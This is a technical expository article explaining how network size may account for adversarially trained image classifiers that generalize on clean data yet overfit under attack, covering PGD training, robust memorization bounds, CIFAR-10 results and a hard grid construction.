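# The network-size explanation of clean generalization with robust overfitting

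## What adversarial training achieves and where it fails

Neural networks that classify photographs almost without error can fail on a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images instead of the originals. An adversarially trained network typically classifies new, unaltered images well and resists almost every attack on its training images, but attacks on new images often succeed. The network-size explanation is one account of this gap. It holds that a moderate number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, is enough to classify new, unaltered images and resist attacks on training images, but that resisting attacks on new images can require astronomically more.

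### Attacks within a fixed radius

An image made of $d$ numbers is a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. The usual rule lets an attacker move it to any point $x'$ within a distance $\delta$, the perturbation radius, so the allowed points form a ball around $x$. The shape of the ball depends on the norm, which defines how distance is measured. In the $\ell_2$ norm, distance is straight-line length, $\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j (x'_j-x_j)^2}$, and the ball is round. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\max_j |x'_j-x_j|$, and the ball is a cube, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by at most $\delta$.

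Most experiments on the subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so $d = 3{,}072$. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A change of that size is hard to see, but an attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full amount moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

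Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a minimum over a maximum. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a network with parameters $\theta$, it reads

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_p\le\delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta,x',y_i).$$

The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less weight to the right label. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the image in the ball with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible.

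Exact solutions of the inner problem do not scale to large networks, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack shifts every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any value more than $\delta$ from the original back within that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255. The trainer then updates $\theta$ by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images. The attack makes training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an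 update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

PGD can miss the worst image, so an error rate measured with it is a lower bound on the true rate. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks would not find anything much worse, though an isolated worse point could still exist. The measured error also depends on the strength of the attack, and one of their networks kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD but 45.8% against twenty.

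### Clean error, robust error and the CGRO classifier

The theory simplifies to two classes, with labels $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. A classifier is a function $f$ whose sign gives the predicted label. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) uses three error rates, two on new data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and one on the training set $\mathcal{S}$ of $N$ examples.

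- Clean test error: $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{sgn}f(x)\neq y\big]$
- Robust test error: $\mathcal{L}^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exists\,x':\ \|x'-x\|_p\le\delta,\ \mathrm{sgn}f(x')\neq y\big]$
- Robust training error: $\mathcal{L}^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal{S}}(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{I}\big\{\exists\,x':\ \|x'-x_i\|_p\le\delta,\ \mathrm{sgn}f(x')\neq y_i\big\}$

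Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An attacker can leave the input unchanged, so robust test error is never below clean test error. The difference between them is the share of inputs that $f$ classifies correctly but that lie within $\delta$ of a point where $f$ gives the wrong label.

Li and Li call $f$ a CGRO classifier, for "clean generalization and robust overfitting", when

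$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=o(1),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal{S}}(f)=o(1),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Omega(1).$$

As the dimension $d$ grows, an error of $o(1)$ shrinks to zero, while an error of $\Omega(1)$ stays above some fixed positive number. The definition therefore strictly applies to a sequence of problems with increasing $d$. CIFAR-10 has a fixed dimension of 3,072, so a network trained on it can only resemble a CGRO classifier.

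### The pattern on CIFAR-10

The resemblance is close. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, set the two kinds of training side by side:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Under attack, training images | not reported | 100% |
| Under attack, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

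Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about eight points and raises robust accuracy by more than forty. The network withstands every attack on its training images but misclassifies more than half of the attacked test images. The test figures for adversarial training are identical to those Mądry and colleagues had published, so this is probably the same network and not an independent replication. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) got much the same result, with 47% robust test accuracy from a network that fully fitted its training set under attack. But on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found robust accuracy of about 90% and only a small gap between training and test. The pattern therefore depends on the data, and an explanation has to account for that.

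Li and Li illustrate the pattern with a learning curve from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). The curve is for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. Clean test accuracy ends at 86.6% and robust test accuracy at 48.6%.

Accuracy under attack has risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles 98 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At the same radius, the models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. That model's shortfall of 18 points is much smaller than the earlier 40. These are all test figures. The leaderboard does not include accuracy under attack on the training images, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the remaining failure is a gap between training and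 test.

### Two meanings of robust overfitting

The name "robust overfitting" covers two different things, and the curve from Rice and colleagues contains both.

Robust overfitting, in its original narrow sense, is a decline in robust test performance over the course of training. In the experiment that introduced this sense, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was cut after 100 passes through the data. Robust test error fell briefly to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust training loss kept falling. Clean test error barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for a smaller residual network, with robust test accuracy peaking just after the first cut and then declining.

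In the wide sense, robust overfitting is a large robust generalization gap, which is robust test error minus robust training error at one point in training. Li and Li use the term this way, as does *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which computes the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy (the same number) and treats a smaller gap as less overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) instead uses "robust generalization" for the gap and "robust overfitting" for the decline.

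The difference matters for any explanation based on network size. The error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% in the same network, with the same number of parameters, so a shortage of parameters cannot by itself explain the rise. Early stopping, which means saving the network as it was when its error was lowest, avoids the rise but still leaves an error of 43.2%. Network size might explain overfitting only in the wide sense, meaning the gap.

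### Network size and VC dimension

The networks in the theory are ReLU networks. Each layer takes the vector $h$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and replaces negative entries with zero:

$$h_{k}=\sigma(W_k h_{k-1}+b_k),\qquad \sigma(t)=\max(0,t).$$

The last layer does not apply $\sigma$. Network size is the number of weights and biases. A network with 3,072 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output has 307,200 + 100 weights and 100 + 1 biases, or 307,401 parameters. Such functions consist of linear pieces, and a larger network can have more of them, so it can form a more intricate boundary between the classes. Mądry and colleagues had already explained why that might matter for robustness. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares around them, and a boundary that avoids all the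 squares then has to bend.

A size is polynomial in $d$ if some fixed power of $d$ bounds it, and exponential if it grows at least as fast as $2^{cd}$ for some constant $c>0$. At $d=3{,}072$, the polynomial $d^2$ is about 9.4 million, while $2^d$ is about $10^{925}$. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, which is far closer to $d^2$ than to $2^d$. But an exponential function can still be small at this $d$ if $c$ is small. For example, $2^{d/1000}$ is only about 8. We therefore can't draw conclusions about CIFAR-10 from a proof of exponential growth without knowing the constant.

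Proving that small networks cannot do a task requires a measure of what a whole family of classifiers can do. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Take straight lines in the plane, with one side labelled $+$ and the other $-$. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. Lines cannot produce every labelling of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, because the side that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can put the ends of one diagonal on one side and the ends of the other diagonal on the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides. So the VC dimension of lines in the plane is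 3.

A lower bound on VC dimension gives a lower bound on network size. Suppose the family of networks with $n$ parameters has VC dimension at most $n^k$ for some fixed $k$, and a task requires a family that can label $2^{cd}$ points in every way. Then $n^k\ge 2^{cd}$, so $n\ge 2^{cd/k}$, which is exponential in $d$. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves its lower bound on network size for ReLU networks and for any other family whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

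### The size explanation

Network size can explain a lack of robustness only if a robust classifier exists. If two points of opposite classes lie within $2\delta$ of each other, the $\delta$-balls around them share a point, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. Li and Li therefore assume that the classes are well separated, meaning more than $2\delta$ apart. A robust classifier then exists, and the only question is whether a network of reasonable size can represent it.

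In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network that was 100% accurate on attacked training images, and they took this as a sign that such networks are expressive enough in practice. Three years later, Li and colleagues proved that robust accuracy on $N$ separated training points takes only about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Perfect robust accuracy on the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network of the same size could be robust on new data. They wrote that the difficulty of achieving robustness on new data "may stem from" the expressive power of practical models, and they offered the link to observed robust accuracy as a conjecture. Li and Li, who brought clean accuracy into the argument, likewise wrote that the difference in size "may lead" adversarial training to a CGRO classifier.

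If a network of polynomial size classifies the clean data accurately, then another network of polynomial size can do the same and also correctly label every point within $\delta$ of each training point (robust memorization). For some well-separated data, low robust error on new points needs exponentially many parameters. Both results are theorems about which networks exist. An inference from them about training is that adversarial training of a network of practical size may produce a CGRO classifier, because the network has enough parameters for that but too few for a robust one. Does this inference explain a network that scores 86.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.6% under attack?

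## Why a polynomial-size network can be accurate on clean data and robust on its training points

The existence of a polynomial-size CGRO classifier is the less surprising of the two results behind this inference. A network that is already accurate needs extra parameters only to become robust on the training images. How many it needs depends heavily on how large the attack radius is compared with the distance between the classes.

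### Robust memorization with about Nd parameters

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can fit the labels of $N$ training points with about $\sqrt N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Bounds on VC dimension show that far fewer would not be enough in general. For 50,000 images, $\sqrt N$ is about 224. But this ordinary memorization only requires correct labels at the $N$ training points and doesn't guarantee them at nearby points.

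Robust memorization has to cover the balls around them as well. Write $2\varepsilon$ for the distance between the closest two training points with different labels. Balls of different classes stay apart as long as $\delta<\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues covered radii up to half of that limit, $\delta<\varepsilon/2$, for two classes of points in the unit ball. They proved that a ReLU network with at most

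$$O\big(Nd\log(d/\delta)+N\,\mathrm{polylog}(N/\delta)\big)$$

parameters can have a robust training error of exactly zero, in the $\ell_2$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $O$ hides a constant factor, and polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. The usual shorthand is $\tilde O(Nd)$, where the tilde hides the logarithms as well.

Their network has one small subnetwork for each positive training point $x_i$, and none for the negative points. In the $\ell_2$ norm the construction goes like this:

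1. The subnetwork approximates the squared distance $\|x-x_i\|_2^2=\sum_j (x_j-x_{i,j})^2$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear and cannot compute a square exactly, but each extra layer can double the number of linear pieces. An error of $\eta$ therefore costs only about $\log(1/\eta)$ parameters per coordinate, and about $d\log(d/\eta)$ for the whole sum.
2. Further layers raise the result to a power, multiply it by a large constant, add 1 and take the reciprocal. This produces a bump $\psi_i(x)$, which is above $3/4$ within $\delta$ of $x_i$ and below $1/(2N)$ beyond some larger radius. That larger radius is small enough to leave out the balls around all negative points.
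3. The network outputs $\Psi(x)=4\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\psi_i(x)-\tfrac52$.

Inside a positive ball, one bump contributes more than 3 and the others are never negative, so $\Psi>\tfrac12$. Inside a negative ball, there are at most $N$ bumps and each contributes less than $2/N$, so $\Psi<-\tfrac12$. Two positive balls may overlap, since the overlap only raises $\Psi$. The factor $d$ in the parameter count comes from the first step, because a subnetwork that measures distance needs every coordinate as input. The first step is simpler in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because ReLU units can compute absolute values and maxima exactly.

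Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the result to every $\ell_\infty$ radius below $\varepsilon$ and to any number of classes. With the classes numbered $1, 2, 3,\dots$, they define for each training point

$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{2\varepsilon-2\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\sigma(x_{i,j}-x_j-\delta)+\sigma(x_j-x_{i,j}-\delta)\Big].$$

The sum measures how far $x$ lies outside the cube around $x_i$. Inside the cube, it is zero and $E_i=y_i$. If $x$ is in a cube of another class, at least one of its coordinates lies outside the range of the cube around $x_i$ by $2\varepsilon-2\delta$ or more, so $E_i\le 0$. The network outputs the largest of $E_1,\dots,E_N$ and 0, which equals the correct label throughout every training cube. Overlap within a class is again harmless, here because the network takes a maximum. The construction has $(N-1)(12d+5)+2$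 nonzero parameters. Its drawback is that some weights grow like $1/(\varepsilon-\delta)$ as the cubes come close to touching.

A computer can construct this network in polynomial time. But Yu and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network of width two can robustly memorize a given dataset. So proving that a robust memorizer exists does not imply that training will find one in a given architecture.

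### Smaller radii cost less

Intuitively, fitting a tiny ball around a training point should take only slightly more parameters than fitting the point alone. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) makes this precise using the ratio $\rho=\delta/\varepsilon$, which runs from 0 for ordinary memorization to 1 for balls that touch. It shows that $\tilde O(Nd\rho^2+d)$ nonzero parameters are enough for $\ell_2$ attacks when $\rho$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$.

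The network needs fewer parameters because its first layer projects the data to a subspace of $m$ dimensions. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$ but leaves the radius of the balls around them unchanged, so balls of different classes overlap if $m$ is too small. Kim and colleagues show that some projection keeps them apart whenever $\rho\le\tfrac25\sqrt{m/d}$. About $6\rho^2d$ dimensions are therefore enough, and each training point then requires about $m$ parameters instead of $d$.

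For $\rho$ below $1/(5N\sqrt d)$, robustness increases the number of parameters needed by at most logarithmic factors, and about $\sqrt N$ parameters suffice, not counting those attached to the inputs. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is about $7\times10^{-8}$, which is far too small to matter in practice. In the range between, the guarantee allows the network to be wrong on a share of each ball's volume, which the designer can make as small as desired but not zero. This does not give zero robust training error, because an attacker needs only one wrong point.

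The savings also largely disappear for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks that most CIFAR-10 experiments use. The proof encloses each cube in an $\ell_2$ ball whose radius is $\sqrt d$ times as large, so it works only for ratios below $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.018. Above that, the construction with $12d$ parameters per point still applies.

### How many parameters a robust memorizer must have

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{Nd}$ on the number of parameters. If a family of networks can robustly memorize every separated dataset of $N$ points, its VC dimension is at least of order $Nd$. Up to logarithms, ReLU networks with $n$ parameters have a VC dimension of at most order $n^2$, so $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{Nd}$.

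The factor $d$ is the surprising part, and two training points are enough to produce it. Pick any pattern of signs $s\in\{-1,+1\}^d$. Put a positive training point at $ts/\sqrt d$ and a negative one at $-ts/\sqrt d$, so that they are $2t$ apart and $\varepsilon=t$. Now consider the $d$ points $(t/\sqrt d)\,e_j$, where $e_j$ is the unit vector along coordinate $j$. The $j$-th of these lies at a distance of

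$$t\sqrt{1-1/d}$$

from the training point whose label is $s_j$. If the radius is larger than this, the point falls inside that ball and the network must label it $s_j$. Since $s$ was arbitrary, the family can label these $d$ points in every possible way. With $N/2$ such pairs, placed far from one another, the same argument covers $Nd/2$ points.

The argument for the $\sqrt{Nd}$ lower bound works only when the balls nearly touch, with a ratio $\rho$ above $\sqrt{1-1/d}$, which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. At smaller ratios, the argument can still use about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ of the coordinates per pair, which gives the bound of order $\sqrt{N/(1-\rho^2)}$ that Kim and colleagues proved. At $\rho=1/2$, this is only 15% above $\sqrt N$. Li and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that the classes of real datasets are much further apart than the usual radius, so $\sqrt{Nd}$ is probably the wrong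 lower bound for real images.

Robustness also requires width. If the first layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates, the input can move in some directions without changing the output. Kim and colleagues derive a bound from this using a dataset in which the origin has one label and the unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$ have the other. An attacker who moves both the origin and some $e_j$ can make their difference equal to any vector within $\rho$ of $e_j$. If one of these vectors lies in a direction that doesn't affect the first layer's output, the network gives both attacked points the same label, so one is misclassified. With $m$ units in the first layer, some $e_j$ is always within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of such a direction. The network is therefore robust only if $m\ge\rho^2d$.

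This rules out the ordinary memorizers that use the fewest parameters. The network of Vardi and colleagues has width 12, so for $d=3{,}072$ there are datasets on which no network that narrow can withstand a ratio above 0.0625. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, found a similar limit that depends on $N$. If the width stays fixed at $k<d$ as the dataset grows, the radius that such networks can guarantee falls at least as fast as $N^{-2/k}$. A width that grows like $\log N$ avoids this. However, the constant in their limit is so large that, for width 12, the limit excludes nothing until $N$ exceeds about $10^{22}$.

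### The numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $N=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$, so $Nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{Nd}$ is about 12,400. The table compares the bounds on the number of nonzero parameters for a ratio of 0.1, chosen only as an illustration.

| Bound | Attacks covered | Parameters | CIFAR-10 size, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough (Li and colleagues) | $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, $\rho<1/2$ | $\tilde O(Nd)$ | 154 million |
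| Enough (Yu and colleagues) | $\ell_\infty$, $\rho<1$ | $(N-1)(12d+5)+2$ | 1.84 billion |
| Enough (Kim and colleagues) | $\ell_2$, $1/(5\sqrt d)<\rho<1$ | $\tilde O(Nd\rho^2+d)$ | 1.5 million |
| Necessary (Kim and colleagues) | $\ell_2$, $\rho\le\sqrt{1-1/d}$ | order $\sqrt{N/(1-\rho^2)}$ | 225 |
| Necessary (Li and colleagues) | $\ell_2$, $\rho$ close to 1 | order $\sqrt{Nd}$ | does not apply |

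Only the 1.84 billion figure is exact. The others omit constants and logarithms, which could easily change them by a factor of ten or more. The gap between the sufficient and necessary network sizes is very large. Kim and colleagues close it, up to logarithms, when the input dimension is at least comparable to the number of training points. It remains open for CIFAR-10, which has sixteen times as many images as dimensions.

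WideResNet-34-10, a residual network common in this research, has about 46.2 million parameters, summed over its layers. That is 30% of $Nd$ and one fortieth of the number in the explicit construction. Yet when Li and Li trained this architecture adversarially at the usual radius, it withstood attacks on 99.57% of its training images.

The theorems therefore don't establish that this network has enough parameters to memorize robustly, but the experiment does. The results are consistent because the constructions have to work for every separated dataset, including ones with arbitrary labels, while photographs of ships have much in common. The architectures also differ. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the first layer of WideResNet-34-10 has 16,384 outputs from only 432 weights. It easily meets the width requirement with very few parameters.

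### Adding accuracy on new images

A robust memorizer can output anything outside the training balls. Li and Li combine it with a network that already classifies new images well. They assume three things about the data distribution.

- **Bounded data.** Inputs lie in a cube $[-\mathcal R,\mathcal R]^d$, where $\mathcal R$ does not grow with $d$.
- **Well-separated classes.** The distance between the two classes is greater than $2\delta$.
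- **A clean classifier of polynomial size.** Some ReLU network $f_{\text{clean}}$ with $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ parameters has a clean test error of $o(1)$ but a robust test error of $\Omega(1)$.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that for any training set of $N$ points from the distribution there is a CGRO classifier with at most $\mathrm{poly}(d)+\tilde O(Nd)$ parameters. The third assumption already includes two of the three properties of a CGRO classifier, accuracy on clean data and failure under attack on new data. The proof has to add robustness on the training points while preserving both.

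The starting point is a function that uses the clean classifier outside the training balls and the stored label inside them:

$$f_{\mathcal S}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big(1-\mathbb I\Big\{x\in\bigcup_{i=1}^N B(x_i,\delta)\Big\}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\mathbb I\{x\in B(x_i,\delta)\}.$$

Here $B(x_i,\delta)$ is the ball of radius $\delta$ around $x_i$. Li and Li then rewrite the function so that each training point contributes a single correction to the clean classifier:

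$$f_{\mathcal S}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^N\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbb I\{\|x-x_i\|\le\delta\}.$$

A ReLU network can imitate the second formula piece by piece. One part of it runs $f_{\text{clean}}$, with $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ parameters. For every training point, another part approximates the squared distance $u=\|x-x_i\|_2^2$ with about $d$ parameters, up to logarithms, just as in robust memorization. Two ReLU units then replace the indicator with a soft version,

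$$q(u)=\frac{\sigma(b-u)-\sigma(a-u)}{b-a},$$

which is 1 for $u\le a$, 0 for $u\ge b$, and a straight ramp in between. A small multiplication network combines $q$ with $y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. It outputs exactly zero when either factor is zero, so distant training points contribute nothing and their errors cannot pile up. Repeating all this $N$ times gives the $\tilde O(Nd)$ extra parameters. The assumption of bounded data matters for the squared distance, because a ReLU network of fixed size can approximate a square only over a bounded range.

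### Repairing the proof

The proof as written has three gaps. Two of them are easy to close, while the third calls for an extra assumption.

The first concerns overlapping balls. Li and Li state that the balls around any two training points are disjoint because the classes are well separated. Separation only keeps apart points of different classes. Two photographs of the same class may be as close as you like. If $k$ balls with label $y$ overlap at $x$, the rewritten formula gives

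$$f_{\text{clean}}(x)+k\big(y-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)=ky-(k-1)f_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

Take $f_{\text{clean}}(x)=5$, $y=1$ and two balls. The clean classifier is right, and confidently so, but the corrected value is $2-5=-3$ and the label comes out wrong. The fix is to clip the clean classifier to the interval $[-1,1]$ first, which takes two more ReLU units:

$$\mathrm{clip}(t)=\sigma(t+1)-\sigma(t-1)-1.$$

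Clipping does not change the sign, so clean accuracy stays the same. With $|f_{\text{clean}}|\le1$ and $y=1$, the value is now at least $k-(k-1)=1$ for any number of overlapping balls. Clipping also makes the multiplication unnecessary. One can instead add $2y_i\,q$ for each training point, because a correction of size 2 is larger than any value between $-1$ and 1.

The second gap is that the proof ends with a network within $o(1)$ of $f_{\mathcal S}$ at every input. No ReLU network can be that close, because ReLU networks are continuous and $f_{\mathcal S}$ is not. For example, if a ball stores the label $+1$ and $f_{\text{clean}}=-1$ just outside it, then $f_{\mathcal S}$ jumps by 2 at the edge, and a continuous function has to be off by at least 1 somewhere nearby.

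The network needs only the right sign, and only at the data points and in the training balls. Let $2\varepsilon$ now be the distance between the two classes themselves. The ramp of the soft indicator should begin at distance $\delta$ from $x_i$ and end no further out than $2\varepsilon-\delta$, so $a=\delta^2$ and $b\le(2\varepsilon-\delta)^2$, with a little slack for errors in the squared distance. The indicator, and therefore the correction, is then zero everywhere within $\delta$ of a point of the opposite class. At new points of the same class, the correction pushes towards the right label, so it cannot create an error. The squared distance has to be accurate to within a fraction of $4\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\delta)$, the largest possible width of the ramp. This accuracy requires only logarithmically many parameters, so the total stays at $\tilde O(Nd)$ unless the margin $\varepsilon-\delta$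 shrinks faster than every power of $1/d$.

The third gap is that the new network might not fail under attack on new data, because the training balls might cover the points where $f_{\text{clean}}$ was vulnerable. Suppose the distribution has only two inputs, $u$ with label $+1$ and $v$ with label $-1$, which are equally likely and $3\delta$ apart. Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be a linear classifier whose boundary lies between them, within $\delta$ of $u$. All three assumptions hold. But a training set of even twenty examples almost certainly contains both inputs. Any network that resists all attacks on that training set then also resists all attacks on new data, so no CGRO classifier of any size exists for this problem.

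So the theorem must also assume that the training balls and their ramps leave a constant share of new inputs vulnerable. This seems a safe assumption for photographs. An attacked version of a new image can lie in the ball around a training image only if the two original images are within $2\delta$ of each other. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, this means that none of their 3,072 values can differ by more than 16 brightness steps out of 255. Apart from near-duplicates, few pairs of images should be that close. A steep ramp that ends just outside the ball affects few additional inputs.

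### Whether trained networks resemble the construction

Adversarial training might still produce something quite different. Li and Li conjecture that trained networks do come to resemble $f_{\mathcal S}$, and they looked for the stored balls directly. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 20 passes through the data, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1, and a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 15 passes, at radius 8/255. For each training image they then computed two quantities over cubes of various radii $r$:

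$$\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le r}\big\|\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x+\xi),y)\big\|_1\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le r}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x+\xi),y)-\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y)\big].$$

The first is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the cube, and the second is the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause. Averaged over the training images, the loss on both datasets was flat within the training radius and very steep beyond it, as it would be for a network that stored a label in each cube.

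A good robust classifier would also be expected to have a flat loss around its training images. Training penalizes a high loss within the radius and does not constrain the loss outside it, so flatness around the training images cannot distinguish memorization from genuine robustness. The comparison with test images is more informative. As training went on, the steepest slope within the radius fell for training images but rose for CIFAR-10 test images. This fits memorization well, though it is largely the robust generalization gap measured with slopes instead of errors.

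Li and Li also prove that the robust generalization gap, measured in loss, is at most a constant times $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ times the average steepest slope over the whole distribution. With $N = 50{,}000$ images and $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ is about 0.996, so the number of images barely affects the bound, which depends almost entirely on the slope. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the average slope around new images grew much faster than the slope around training images, and the gap grew along with it.

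*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner test of memorization by assigning completely random labels to the training images. No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can fit them under attack only by storing them one by one. Standard PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES, a variant that penalizes changes in the prediction within the ball and keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, succeeded. Deep networks therefore have the capacity to memorize random labels robustly, and the failure of PGD training points to unstable optimization rather than a shortage of parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether networks of practical size also memorize this way when the labels make sense.

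There is good evidence that adversarially trained networks do more than store balls around the training images when the labels are real. Suppose $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained in the standard way, which withstood attacks on only 3.5% of test images. Adding stored balls would raise robust training accuracy to 100% and leave both robust and clean test accuracy almost unchanged. Adversarial training instead lowered clean accuracy by eight points and made the network robust on more than forty percent of test images that no training ball comes near.

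## Why robustness on new data can need exponentially many parameters

A robust memorizer needs about $d$ parameters for each training point, but a network that resists attacks on new data has to give the right label around every point the distribution can produce. A cube in $d$ dimensions has room for exponentially many points that are far apart, and if their labels follow no simple rule, a network can only get them right by storing them. Li and colleagues proved that robustness on new data can need exponentially many parameters even when a single hyperplane separates the two classes.

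### Separated classes can be hard even without an attacker

A grid in the cube $[0,1]^d$ with a spacing of $2\varepsilon$ along every axis has at least $(2\varepsilon)^{-d}$ points, and any two of them are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. So any way of labeling the points with two classes keeps the classes at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Now take a family of networks that can classify every such pair of classes without error. It can label the grid in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $(2\varepsilon)^{-d}$. Networks with $n$ parameters have a VC dimension of at most about $n^2$, up to a logarithm, and Li and colleagues conclude that

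$$n=\Omega\Big((2\varepsilon)^{-d/2}\,\big(d\log\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\big)^{-1/2}\Big).$$

This result concerns clean data, with no attacker. Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but a network of reasonable size may still be unable to classify that data.

That makes the result a poor explanation of adversarial training, as Li and colleagues point out, because networks of ordinary size do classify new photographs well. An explanation needs data that are easy to classify without an attack but hard to classify under one.

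### The hard grid distribution

Li and colleagues construct such data by adding one coordinate to each point in the grid. This coordinate encodes the point's label, but the signal is so small that an attacker can erase it.

Let $K=\lfloor 1/(2\varepsilon)\rfloor$. Index the grid points by $i=(i_1,\dots,i_{d-1})$, where each entry runs from 1 to $K$, and let $\phi$ be any function that assigns $-1$ or $+1$ to each of the $K^{d-1}$ indices. The data points are

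$$x_\phi(i)=\Big(\frac{i_1}{K},\ \dots,\ \frac{i_{d-1}}{K},\ \frac12+\varepsilon_0\,\phi(i)\Big),\qquad y=\phi(i),$$

and each is equally likely. The attack radius is $\delta=c\varepsilon$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1, and the shift $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\delta$.

In the distribution for $K=4$ and $d=3$, sixteen points form a four-by-four grid near height $\tfrac12$. Points with label $+1$ sit slightly above that height and points with label $-1$ slightly below it. From directly above, the points form a regular pattern that doesn't reveal the labels, but from the side they form two thin layers, one for each class. There are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ ways to label the grid, and each gives a different distribution.

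The function $f(x)=x_d-\tfrac12$, which has one weight and one bias, classifies all clean data correctly. It is also easy to learn. Li and colleagues show that for any two linearly separable classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a hyperplane with a clean error of at most $\beta$ from about $d/\beta^2$ random examples. For $d=3{,}072$ and an error of 5%, that is about 1.2 million examples, up to a constant factor.

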